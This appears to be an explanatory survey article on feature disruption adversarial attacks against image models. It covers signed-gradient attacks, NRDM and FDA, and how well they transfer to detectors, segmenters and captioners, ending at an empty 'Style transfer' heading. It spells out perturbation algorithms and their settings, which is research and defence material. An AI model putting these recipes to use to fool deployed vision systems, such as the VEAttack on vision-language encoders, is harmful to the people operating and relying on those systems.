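# Feature disruption attacks on image models and how task-agnostic they are

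## Adversarial perturbations, feature maps and shared backbones

A feature disruption attack makes an image-recognition network fail by slightly altering an image's pixels so that the activations inside the network (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) move far from their normal values. Most other attacks on image models search for pixel changes that make a classifier output the wrong label. Since 2018 researchers have proposed feature disruption as a more general attack, and often call it "task-agnostic". They expect the damage to carry over to object detectors, segmentation networks and other systems that start from similar features. How task-agnostic the attacks are depends on how the term is defined.

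### The signed-gradient attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model fail. To keep it small, the attacker sets a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and typical budgets are 8 or 16, about 3 or 6 per cent of that range.

Changes of this size matter because they add up across many input values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a simple model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n input values by ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with n even though ε stays the same. A colour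 image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the attacker can shift every one in the direction that increases the sum. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel out.

A deep network is not a single weighted sum, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that it behaves linearly enough for the same recipe to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) starts from a loss function J, which measures how wrong the network's output is. For a classifier this is normally the cross-entropy loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label y. The gradient of J with respect to the image x shows, for every pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry and spends the whole budget in one step:

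x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The iterative version (I-FGSM) takes several smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each one, and clips any pixel value outside the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is closely related. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) uses that name only for the clipped loop that starts from a random point near the clean image.

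All of this requires the network's weights. An attacker who lacks them can compute the perturbation on a different network, the source model, and then feed the perturbed image to the target model. Success on the target model is called transfer, and the iterative attack can transfer worse than the one-step attack. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) computed perturbations on the classifier Inception-v3 with ε = 16 and tested them on another classifier, ResNet-152. One-step FGSM fooled the source model on 72.3% of images and the target model on 25.3%. Ten steps of I-FGSM fooled the source model on 100% of images but the target model on only 16.2%. They attributed the weaker transfer to overfitting, in which a greedy search settles on a flaw specific to the source model.

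Their remedy, MI-FGSM, adds momentum. The attack keeps a running total g of past gradients and follows the sign of that total instead of the latest gradient alone:

g ← μ · g + ∇ₓJ(x′, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x′, y)‖₁

x′ ← x′ + α · sign(g)

The division rescales each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, so that no single step dominates, and μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. With μ = 1, the setting Dong and colleagues used, they do not fade. The success rate on ResNet-152 rose to 35.6% and stayed at 100% on the source model. MI-FGSM became the standard baseline, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as the default optimiser for most of the attack types in its benchmark. MI-FGSM requires the label y and a source model that outputs a label.

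### Feature maps, backbones and heads

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image. Each filter produces a high number where the patch beneath it resembles the filter's pattern and a low number elsewhere. The outputs of one filter over all positions form a channel, and the stack of channels is the layer's feature map. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's map. VGG-16 is an older classifier that many attackers use as a source model. For a 224 by 224 image, its third block of layers produces a map of 56 by 56 positions, each with 256 activations, one per channel.

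Four channels are enough to show how the attacks work. If their activations at one image location are (5, 1, 0.5, 1.5), the mean is 2. The first channel responds to part of the object, such as a dog's ear, and is well above the mean. The other three respond faintly to patterns that are barely present. A later layer that detects the dog relies mostly on the 5.

MI-FGSM lowers that 5 only if doing so reduces the score of the correct class. A feature disruption attack uses an objective computed directly from the activations. This objective may reward any movement away from the clean values, flattening all four towards 2, or pushing the strong channel down and the weak ones up. The attacker replaces J with this objective and can leave the rest of the loop (gradient, step, clip) unchanged.

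Engineers divide a vision network into a backbone, which turns the image into features, and a task head, which turns the features into an answer. A classification head outputs one score per class, a detection head outputs boxes with labels, and a segmentation head assigns a class to every pixel. Training a backbone from scratch takes a lot of computation, so engineers often take one already trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, then attach a new head and train further. A few backbone designs are especially common, most of all the ResNets, a family of convolutional networks numbered by their depth. Vision transformers (ViTs) also serve as backbones. They cut the image into patches, turn each patch into a vector called a token, and relate the tokens to one another through a mechanism called attention.

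### The shared-feature hypothesis

Dong and colleagues attribute transfer between classifiers to similar decision boundaries. Two networks that sort the same kinds of photograph divide them up in roughly the same way, so an image pushed across a boundary in one is often across the matching boundary in the other. This does not explain transfer to a model that does a different job, such as a network that draws boxes around text, which has no boundary between dogs and cats. If a perturbation computed on a classifier still harms that network, the two presumably have something in common well before the output.

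Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, hypothesised that the simple features early convolutional layers detect are much alike across vision models, whatever the task. If an attack makes these features useless, the later layers have no usable input.

Every head on a shared backbone takes its input from that backbone, so damage to the features reaches all the heads, although a head may tolerate some of it. This follows almost directly from the architecture. It is less certain that a separate backbone, with its own weights, computes features similar enough for the same pixel changes to damage them too.

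There is decent evidence that different networks learn similar features, at least in their lowest layers. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the lowest layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other half's classes. With one or two copied layers, the hybrid did almost as well as a network trained entirely on those classes. Copying the third layer as well lowered accuracy a little, and copying layers four to seven lowered it clearly more. Part of that loss also appeared, in the middle layers, when the copied layers came from a network trained on the same classes, so it came from separating neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other rather than from the change of classes.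 Both networks were classifiers with the same design, so the experiment supports general early features only for such networks.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) compares layers using an index called centered kernel alignment. The index measures how similar one layer's activations are for each pair of images, does the same for another layer, and then measures how closely the two sets of similarities match. Networks trained on different datasets had similar representations in their early layers but not in their later ones.

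The evidence for transformers is coarser. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled individual neurons with descriptive words in four vision transformers and, for comparison, a ResNet-50. Colour words dominated the transformers' first layer, and words for objects and living things dominated the layers near the output. Convolutional networks follow a similar progression. But two networks that both have neurons for "green" can compute greenness from the pixels in quite different ways.

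Some recent work goes further than the original hypothesis. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025) studied depthwise separable networks, a type of convolutional network that filters each channel separately before mixing them, and found that even the deep filters stay general across datasets and architectures. Their second 2025 paper, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, found that most of the thousands of filters in such networks are rescaled and shifted copies of just eight patterns. That result concerns the spatial filters, and networks can still differ in how they mix channels.

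These studies all compared trained networks on ordinary images, without attacking them. Two layers may respond alike to ordinary edges but differ in the small weights that an adversarial perturbation exploits. The similarity between layers makes shared vulnerability plausible, but testing it requires perturbed images.

### Three claims in one word

When authors call an attack task-agnostic, they may mean that it is label-free, meaning that the attacker needs neither a class label nor a task loss to compute the perturbation. Readers can check this in the algorithm. A label-free attack is convenient because the attacker can use unlabelled photographs, but being label-free does not indicate how much harm the attack does or where.

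They may instead mean cross-task transfer, which is harm to a model that does a different task from the source model. Attacks that need labels can also transfer this way. Lu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-152 classifier with MI-FGSM, which needed labels, and the resulting images also lowered the object detector Faster R-CNN's score on COCO photographs to 7.0. Their own label-free feature attack lowered it to 2.3.

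The strongest meaning of "task-agnostic" includes cross-architecture transfer, which means harming a model whose backbone differs in design from the source model's. Experiments on detectors often provide little evidence of this. The Faster R-CNN in that test uses a ResNet-50, a smaller relative of the source model, so the result is good evidence that harm transfers across tasks but poor evidence that it transfers to unrelated backbones. Five of the seven detection and segmentation models that Lu and colleagues attacked had ResNet backbones.

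YOLOv3, a detector built on a backbone called DarkNet-53, gives a somewhat better test. It still scored 22.7 under the same label-free attack, compared with 2.3 for the other detector. Something other than the backbone probably accounts for much of this gap, because when Lu and colleagues used VGG-16, which is not a ResNet, as the source model, the detectors' scores changed little, to 19.8 and 2.5 respectively.

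DarkNet-53 is still a convolutional network. Transfer to a transformer is a harder test, and an attack's success rate can drop sharply even when the task stays the same. Wang and colleagues computed MI-FGSM perturbations on a ResNet-50 classifier and measured success rates of 57.9% on VGG-16 and 14.5% on a ViT.

### Reading the scores

For classifiers, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of perturbed images that the target model misclassifies. This rate can include errors that the model already made on the clean images. Dong and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only on 1,000 images that all their models classified correctly when clean. The problem may have affected one model in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, which had undergone adversarial training (training on perturbed images to resist them). Switching from the weak I-FGSM attack to the stronger MI-FGSM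 raised the success rate on this model only from 39.7% to 40.6%, compared with 36.5% to 57.9% on VGG-16. The small increase suggests that the adversarially trained model made most of those errors before any attack.

Studies also use different denominators when they report attack success. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fooling rate" that counts only the images that have already fooled the source model. An attack that often fails on its source model can look much better on that measure than on the plain success rate.

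Attacks on detection and segmentation models try to lower mean average precision (mAP) and mean intersection over union (mIoU), respectively. mAP is higher when a detector finds more of the objects in an image with fewer false alarms, and a predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box sufficiently. For each class, mIoU divides the number of pixels that both the prediction and the ground truth assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it, then averages the results over classes. Papers usually report both scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

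A low score after an attack shows harm only if the clean score was high. Lu and colleagues do not report clean mAP alongside their COCO results, so YOLOv3's score of 22.7 after the attack could reflect a large drop or a small one. On ImageNet, where many images have no hand-drawn boxes, they treated each model's output on the clean image as the ground truth, which fixes the clean score at 100. This makes the models easier to compare, but the score then measures how much the output changed, so a detector that was already wrong counts as harmed if the attack makes it wrong in a different way.

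## Neural representation distortion (2018): pushing features away from the clean image

The most direct way to disrupt an image's features is to make them as different as possible from the clean image's. In *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018) introduced an attack that does only this, the neural representation distortion method (NRDM). It uses no labels, and they tested it on classifiers, an object detector and a segmentation network.

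### Forerunners

Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, computed a single perturbation to add to every image, without using any photographs. They fed the perturbation itself into a classifier and adjusted it to raise the average activation at every convolutional layer. They reasoned that filters that respond strongly to everything no longer distinguish one image from another. With ε = 10, a perturbation computed on VGG-16 changed that network's prediction on 47.1% of ImageNet validation images, and the predictions of four other classifiers on 34.3% to 46.5%. The attack needs no labels, but it cannot target the features of a particular image.

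*Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2018) describes TAP, an attack that computes a new perturbation for each image. TAP adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy loss: the distance between the clean and perturbed feature maps, summed over many layers, and a term that favours smooth perturbations. It uses the source model's own prediction in place of the true label, so nobody has to label the images, but it is not label-free because it still relies on a classification loss.

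Gu and colleagues list NRDM as a successor to TAP. In NRDM, Naseer and colleagues dropped TAP's label loss and smoothness term. They measured the feature distance at only one layer because adding more layers did not notably raise the success rate.

They justified relying on distance alone by pointing to a pattern in existing attacks. When they computed perturbations on Inception-v3 with I-FGSM, taking more steps distorted the features less, and the perturbations also transferred less well to Inception-v4. With MI-FGSM, the distortion persisted as the number of steps increased. They concluded that an attacker could improve transfer by maximising the distortion directly. Two attacks on one pair of networks are weak evidence that feature distortion causes transfer, but the idea was easy to test.

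### The algorithm

The source model is a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, and the chosen layer, conv3-3, is the last convolutional layer in its third block. If F(x) is this layer's feature map for the clean image x, the attack maximises the squared distance

L(x′) = ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖²

which adds up the squared change in every activation. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add random noise to the clean image to get a starting point x′.
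2. Run x′ through VGG-16 as far as conv3-3 and compute L.
3. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip any value that is now more than ε from its clean value, then return to step 2, for up to 100 rounds.

The attack needs the random noise because the gradient is zero at the clean image. By the chain rule,

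∇L(x′) = 2Jᵀ(F(x′) − F(x))

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the pixels. When x′ equals x, the term in brackets is zero, so every entry of the gradient is zero and the signed step moves nothing. A little noise makes the difference non-zero and gives the attack a direction. TAP can start from the clean image because its label loss supplies a gradient there.

NRDM also takes unusually large steps. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM usually take ten steps of ε/10, while NRDM moves every pixel by the full ε at each step. It then clips the result to stay within the budget, so a pixel can cross its whole allowed range in two steps.

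### Distance without direction

Squared distance measures how far the activations move, but not whether the movement hides the object. In the earlier example of four channels, (5, 1, 0.5, 1.5), lowering the dog's-ear channel from 5 to 2 adds 3² = 9 to the objective. Raising it to 8 instead also adds 9, although this makes the ear stand out more. Raising the third channel from 0.5 to 3.5 adds 9 as well, and may or may not mislead the later layers.

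The random start helps determine which of these happens. The gradient of the objective with respect to a single activation is twice that activation's current displacement. If the noise moves the first channel up to 5.1, the gradient pushes it further up, and if the noise moves it down to 4.9, the gradient pushes it further down. Channels in a real network do not move independently, since each pixel affects many of them, but the objective still does not favour the harmful direction. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2021) criticises NRDM for this reason, arguing that it disturbs features indiscriminately.

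Squaring also favours a few large changes over many small ones. Moving one channel by 3 scores 9, while moving three channels by 1 each scores 3. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, found this kind of imbalance in two later attacks that train a separate network to generate perturbations. Both attacks targeted a whole layer, but they mostly disrupted neurons related to a single concept, such as a circular text pattern, and left most other neurons largely unaffected. One of them, LTP, maximises the same squared distance as NRDM, but NRDM computes each perturbation from scratch, so it may spread its changes differently.

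### Results on classifiers

Naseer and colleagues tested NRDM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs from a 2017 attack competition. The table gives the percentage of these photographs that each target model still classified correctly at ε = 16, with VGG-16 as the source model. DIM is a label-based attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient.

| Target model | Clean | Fast Feature Fool | MI-FGSM | DIM | NRDM |
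|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 95.3 | 61.7 | 16.9 | 12.9 | 5.1 |
| Inception-v4 | 97.7 | 60.8 | 18.7 | 15.2 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 96.1 | 72.8 | 24.9 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 100.0 | 76.1 | 26.1 | 19.7 | 13.6 |
| VGG-19 | 85.5 | 44.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 |

NRDM reduced the accuracy of Inception-ResNet-v2 from 100% to 13.6%, and to 12.7% when Zhou and colleagues added momentum and DIM's random resizing. When they instead added random noise with the same budget, the model still classified 97.8% of the images correctly.

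NRDM did more damage than the label-based attacks on the four models outside the VGG family, but less on VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of the source model. This would be expected if label-based attacks rely on quirks shared by similar models, while feature attacks rely more on what different architectures have in common. The results support cross-architecture transfer between convolutional networks, but not cross-task transfer, since all the models are classifiers. NRDM also had no consistent lead on adversarially trained models.

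Inception-v3 also ranked the correct class among its five most likely on only 10.2% of the images after NRDM, compared with 42.0% after MI-FGSM. A follow-up paper, *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020), suggested that label-based attacks move an image just over the boundary into a neighbouring class, while the feature attack pushes it much further away.

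NRDM had some advantages in this comparison that were unrelated to its objective. It ran for up to 100 steps of size 16, while MI-FGSM and DIM ran for ten steps of size 1.6. The difference in step count is defensible, because in Naseer and colleagues' tests the two label-based attacks reached full strength within ten steps, while NRDM kept improving. The difference in step size is harder to justify, because according to Gu and colleagues, other researchers found that steps of the full ε also made label-based attacks more successful.

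Later reruns suggest that these settings mattered a lot. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* used the same competition images, source model, layer and budget, but ran NRDM with momentum and only ten steps of size 1.6. MI-FGSM fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 on 74.6% of the images, almost the same as in the original experiment. NRDM, which had originally done better than MI-FGSM, fell from 86.4% to 57.1%.

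With other source models, NRDM can still outperform MI-FGSM at ten steps. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022), perturbations computed on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 on 61.3% of images with NRDM and 41.1% with MI-FGSM. With ResNet-152 as the source, the figures were 70.9% and 47.5%. But with the same two input and gradient refinements added to both attacks, MI-FGSM did better than NRDM, at 70.0% to 66.7% from Inception-v3 and 76.7% to 55.9% from ResNet-152. NRDM therefore transfers between convolutional classifiers without labels, but whether it transfers better than a label-based attack depends on the source model and the settings.

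The results also depend on image size and dataset. Naseer and colleagues attacked small ResNets trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs), using small convolutional networks as source models. On MNIST, NRDM reduced accuracy to 23.5% and MI-FGSM reduced it to 48.2%. On CIFAR-10, MI-FGSM was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 16.6%, compared with 24.0% for NRDM.

### Results on detection and segmentation

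For the cross-task tests, Naseer and colleagues again computed the perturbations on VGG-16. They attacked the detector RetinaNet on COCO photographs and the segmentation network SegNet-Basic on CamVid, a set of street scenes filmed from a car. The 2020 follow-up renamed the attack "self-supervised perturbation" and added Mask R-CNN as a target, an instance segmentation network that draws a box around each object and traces its outline.

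| Target model and task | Measure | Clean | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, detection | mAP | 53.78 | 22.75 | 5.16 |
| Mask R-CNN, detection | mAP | 59.5 | 31.8 | 9.7 |
| Mask R-CNN, instance segmentation | mAP | 56.8 | 29.4 | 8.8 |
| SegNet-Basic, segmentation | pixel accuracy | 79.70 | 52.48 | 32.59 |

These drops are large, and unlike Lu and colleagues' COCO results, they come with clean scores. It also helped that the attack needs no labels. ImageNet has no "road" or "sky" class, so a classifier's label loss is poorly suited to attacking a street scene, whereas a feature distance works on any photograph.

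The RetinaNet result is evidence that the attack transfers across both tasks and architectures. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017), which introduced RetinaNet, describes its backbone as a ResNet with extra layers that combine features at several scales. VGG-16 lacks the shortcut connections that define a ResNet. However, both backbones were first trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so the test cannot show whether the transfer comes from what convolutional networks have in common or from their shared training data.

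SegNet-Basic gives a cleaner test than the full SegNet, which would be an easy target because its backbone is the convolutional layers of VGG-16. In *SegNet*, Badrinarayanan, Kendall and Cipolla (2015) designed the Basic version as a smaller network with four encoding layers and 7 by 7 pixel filters, compared with 3 by 3 in VGG-16. They trained it from random weights on 367 CamVid images. It therefore did not share its design, weights or training images with the source model, yet it lost more than half its pixel accuracy at ε = 16.

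The Mask R-CNN results are relevant to the claim that damage to one backbone harms every task built on it. At ε = 16, the network's detection and instance segmentation scores both fell by about 84%. The two results are not independent, however, because the network traces outlines only inside the boxes it has already found, so when it misses an object it fails at both tasks.

Naseer and colleagues did not compare NRDM with any other attack, or with random noise, on RetinaNet or SegNet-Basic in either paper. The scores therefore show that NRDM harms these models, but not that disrupting features harms them more than a label-based attack would. Random noise barely affects large ImageNet classifiers, but SegNet-Basic, a small network trained on 367 images, could be much more fragile.

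The 2020 paper allows a rough comparison for Mask R-CNN. To test a defence, Naseer and colleagues attacked the same kind of model with CDA, an earlier method that trains a generator network using a loss on a classifier's output. At ε = 16, CDA lowered detection mAP from 59.9 to 8.1, while the feature attack reached 9.7. At ε = 8, the feature attack was somewhat stronger, with an mAP of 31.8 compared with 35.2 for CDA. The attacks also used different source models, ResNet-152 for CDA and VGG-16 for the feature attack, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their objectives. Even so, the attack based on a classifier's output harmed the detector about as much as the feature attack did.

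### JPEG compression and smoothing

An operator might try to remove a perturbation by processing each image before the model receives it. Naseer and colleagues tested JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and total-variation smoothing, which produces an image close to the input but with smaller differences between neighbouring pixels. They did not design the attack to counter either defence.

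JPEG compression hardly helped. At ε = 16, RetinaNet scored between 4.3 and 4.7 with compression, slightly worse than the 5.16 it scored without. SegNet-Basic gained at most three points, at a compression level that lowered its score on clean images by eleven points.

Smoothing worked better against the smaller perturbations. At ε = 8, the stronger of two smoothing settings raised RetinaNet's score from 22.75 to 32.21 and SegNet-Basic's from 52.48 to 59.52. At ε = 16, the same setting raised them only to 9.56 and 34.57. It also lowered RetinaNet's score on clean images from 53.78 to 42.79 and SegNet-Basic's from 79.70 to 70.38, which is a serious drawback because the defence has to run on every image.

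On classifiers, smoothing weakened NRDM much more than it weakened the label-based attacks. With the stronger setting, Inception-v3's accuracy rose from 5.1% to 24.0% under NRDM, but only from 16.9% to 19.8% under MI-FGSM and from 12.9% to 15.8% under DIM, so NRDM went from the most damaging of the three attacks to the least. Some of its strength on this model therefore came from fine pixel patterns that smoothing removes, and its lead over label-based attacks may not hold in systems that denoise their input.

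## The Feature Disruptive Attack (2019): reversing strong and weak activations

NRDM rewards any movement away from the clean features, even movement that makes the object easier to recognise. In *FDA*, Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019) introduced the Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA), which specifies the direction of movement. It weakens the activations that are strong on the clean image and strengthens the weak ones. They designed it after finding that label-based attacks change a classifier's answer but leave much of the image's content in the later layers, where a system with a different task could still use it.

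### Content that survives a label-based attack

Their visual evidence comes from feature inversion, which reconstructs an image from a layer's activations. They used the method that Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied to convolutional networks. If Φ₀ stands for the activations, the method searches for an image x that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

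The first term measures how far the activations of x are from Φ₀. The second, R, penalises images that do not look like photographs, such as those whose neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ sets its weight. The search starts from random noise and follows the gradient. Later layers discard detail, so several images can match the same activations equally well. Mahendran and Vedaldi recovered five different versions of one photograph from the same 1,000 activations near a network's output.

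Ganeshan and his co-authors reconstructed images from the features of a clean image, an image attacked with PGD on a label loss, and an image attacked with FDA. On VGG-16 and Inception-v3, the PGD reconstruction looked much like the clean one, although the classifier gave a different answer. The FDA reconstruction from the later layers showed almost nothing of the original.

The PGD result is the stronger half of this evidence. R contains no information about the photograph, so a recognisable reconstruction must come from the features. An unrecognisable one is harder to interpret. The attacked image has exactly the activations the search is meant to match, and to a person it still looks like the original photograph. The search misses it because it starts from noise and because R steers it away from fine adversarial patterns. Inversion can also fail on inputs that nobody has attacked. In *Adversarial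 Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), inverting ordinary classifiers from random noise gave no meaningful images for such inputs.

### The objective

Ideally, the attacker would lower the activations that support the network's current answer and raise the rest. Finding out which ones support it is difficult, so FDA uses strength as a stand-in. At each location in a feature map, it takes the mean of the clean activations across all channels. Activations above that mean form the strong set, and those below it form the weak set. Both sets stay fixed while the image changes. The score for one layer is

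L = log ‖weak activations‖ − log ‖strong activations‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares, taken over every location in the layer. FDA adds up the scores after every nonlinear step in the network, then changes the pixels within the budget to raise the total. The attack is label-free.

In the earlier example of four channels, (5, 1, 0.5, 1.5), the mean is 2, so the dog's-ear channel is strong and the other three are weak. The clean score is log(1.87/5) = −0.98. If all four channels become 2, the score rises to 0.55. If the attack reverses them, to (0.5, 3, 3, 3), it rises to 2.34. Flattening is therefore only a step toward FDA's goal, whereas it is the goal of a later attack, dispersion reduction. Raising the dog's-ear channel from 5 to 8 would add 9 to NRDM's objective but lower FDA's score to −1.45.

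The logarithms make the score depend only on the ratio between the two sets. Doubling every activation leaves the score unchanged, so layers with large values do not dominate the sum. Among the weak channels, those with larger activations rise fastest, because the derivative of log ‖weak activations‖ with respect to one weak activation a is a divided by the sum of the squared weak activations. In the example, that is 0.43 for the channel at 1.5 and 0.14 for the channel at 0.5. A channel at exactly zero has a derivative of zero, so FDA mostly amplifies patterns the network already responds to weakly. Unlike NRDM's gradient, FDA's is generally not zero at the clean image, so the attack does not need a random start.

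Ganeshan and his co-authors acknowledged that strength is a crude guide to importance, since a strong channel may respond to the background while a weak one may matter for the answer. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* criticises the channel mean for this reason and weights channels by gradients instead. In *Supplementary for FDA* (2019), Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu found that one mean for the whole layer worked almost as well as a separate mean at each location. A whole-layer median did worse. It changed the label of 85% of images on Inception-v3, down from 100%, and 73% on PNASNet, a classifier designed by automated search, down from 99%.

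### Distance from the clean features

To measure the disruption, Ganeshan and his co-authors attacked 1,000 images at ε = 8 with ten steps and compared the clean and attacked activations just before the final classification layer. Their main measure was cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of activations are proportional and 1 when they are at right angles. These figures all come from the source model, so they do not measure transfer to other models.

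| Network | PGD away from the predicted class | PGD towards the least likely class | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| PNASNet-Large | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

FDA has a clear lead on VGG-16 and ResNet-152 but little or no lead on the other three models. With ε = 16 and twenty steps, PGD towards the least likely class moved the features further than FDA on Inception-ResNet-v2 (0.54 against 0.50) and PNASNet (0.87 against 0.85). By this measure, label-based attacks do not always leave the features close to their clean values. FDA was also only slightly ahead on Inception-v3 by a second measure, which compares the ranking of the activations instead of their sizes. It scored 19.0, against 17.4 for the same PGD attack.

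### How far the label moves

The attack success rate treats every wrong answer alike, whether a classifier mistakes a terrier for another terrier or for a teapot. Ganeshan and colleagues proposed two measures that distinguish these cases. Both use the classifier's ranking of all 1,000 ImageNet classes from most to least likely:

- The old label's new rank is the position, after the attack, of the class that the network originally put first. A high number means that the network no longer considers the original answer plausible.
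- The new label's old rank is the position, before the attack, of the class that the network now puts first. A high number means that the new answer is unrelated to the original one.

They averaged each measure over the misclassified images. At ε = 8 with ten steps, every attack in the table below changed the label on at least 99% of images. The margin attack raises the score of the next-highest-scoring class above that of the predicted class.

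| Attack | ResNet-152, old label's new rank | ResNet-152, new label's old rank | Inception-v3, old label's new rank | Inception-v3, new label's old rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD away from the predicted class | 426.8 | 40.5 | 670.5 | 126.5 |
| PGD with the margin loss | 85.2 | 33.0 | 133.7 | 71.0 |
| PGD towards the least likely class | 306.7 | 968.6 | 326.7 | 951.8 |
| FDA | 685.8 | 593.7 | 768.0 | 580.9 |

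PGD away from the predicted class pushes that class well down the ranking, but usually replaces it with one that was already fairly plausible. PGD towards the least likely class switches the prediction to an unlikely class by design, but leaves the original class higher in the ranking. FDA both pushes the original class far down the ranking and replaces it with one that was originally unlikely.

A random ranking would put the old label at about 500 on average. FDA pushes it to 686 on ResNet-152 and 768 on Inception-v3, so the network's output is now evidence against the original class, not just a lack of evidence for it. This is consistent with an objective that reverses activations, but PGD away from the predicted class also pushed the old label past 500 on Inception-v3.

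There is independent evidence that label-based attacks tend to move images into similar classes. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues examined 289,244 adversarial images that transferred between seven classifiers. The target model put 71% of them into one of the five classes it had ranked highest for the clean image. Of the images of dogs and other canines, 85% ended up in another canine class, although canines make up only 13% of ImageNet classes. The procedure may explain part of this, because Ozbulak and colleagues stopped each attack once it succeeded, which favours classes just across the decision boundary.

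### Captioning through a known feature extractor

If a label-based attack leaves content in the features, it should do less damage than FDA to a system that uses those features for another purpose. Ganeshan and his co-authors tested this on the image captioner from *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016). The captioner uses a convolutional network to turn the image into a list of numbers and a recurrent network to turn those numbers into a sentence, one word at a time. In the attacked version, the convolutional network started as an Inception-v3 classifier trained on ImageNet. Its developers then trained it for two million more steps as part of the captioner.

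The attackers computed their perturbations using only the original Inception-v3 classifier. They called this a "gray-box" setting because the attacker knows which feature extractor the system started from, but not the task, the sentence generator or the adjusted weights. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) similarly assumes that the attacker can download a public pre-trained encoder but has no access to the tasks that others build on it.

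The main score is CIDEr, which measures how well the word sequences in a caption match those in captions that people wrote for the same image. It gives more weight to informative phrases than to common ones.

| Attack on the original Inception-v3 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD away from the predicted class | 71.7 | 48.0 | 35.3 |
| PGD towards the least likely class | 80.4 | 47.1 | 23.6 |
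| MI-FGSM | 63.2 | 49.2 | 38.3 |
| FDA | 16.3 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

The captioner scored 103.2 on clean images and 2.8 when its input was pure noise. At ε = 8, FDA made the captions almost as uninformative as those for noise. FDA at ε = 4 did more damage than any of the label-based attacks at ε = 16. At ε = 8, SPICE, a score that focuses on the objects and relations in a caption, fell from 18.1 to 2.0 under FDA and to about 10 under the label-based attacks.

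Extra training gave the captioner little protection. When Ganeshan and his co-authors ran the attacks with full access to the captioner, FDA lowered CIDEr to 4.1, only slightly below the 4.9 it reached when they used the original classifier to craft the attack. An attack designed for captioning lowered CIDEr to 10.8, and using PGD to push the image away from its predicted class lowered it to 31.7.

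On Inception-v3, FDA moved the features only slightly further than PGD did (a cosine distance of 0.55 versus 0.51), but it left the captioner with about a tenth of the score. The direction of the change seems to matter more than its size, at least for this task. However, FDA disrupts every layer, while the table gives the distance only for the last layer before the classifier.

The label-based attacks also transferred across tasks, though less effectively, and still cut CIDEr by more than half at ε = 8. Ganeshan and his co-authors did not run NRDM or any other feature-distance attack on the captioner, so it is unclear whether reversal is necessary. Attacking internal activations may have been enough. *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that an attack on a captioner's feature extractor succeeds much less often through the classification layer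 than through an internal layer.

A more recent attack, *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), did comparable damage with a simple distance measure. It targets CLIP, a vision transformer that many systems use to supply a language model with image features. The attack only turns the image's features away from their original direction, by minimising their cosine similarity to the clean features. With ε = 4, it lowered the average CIDEr of three models that share the encoder from 104.8 to 5.8. On one of these models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, CIDEr fell to 7.1 with cosine similarity but only to 39.6 with Euclidean distance.

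### Style transfer

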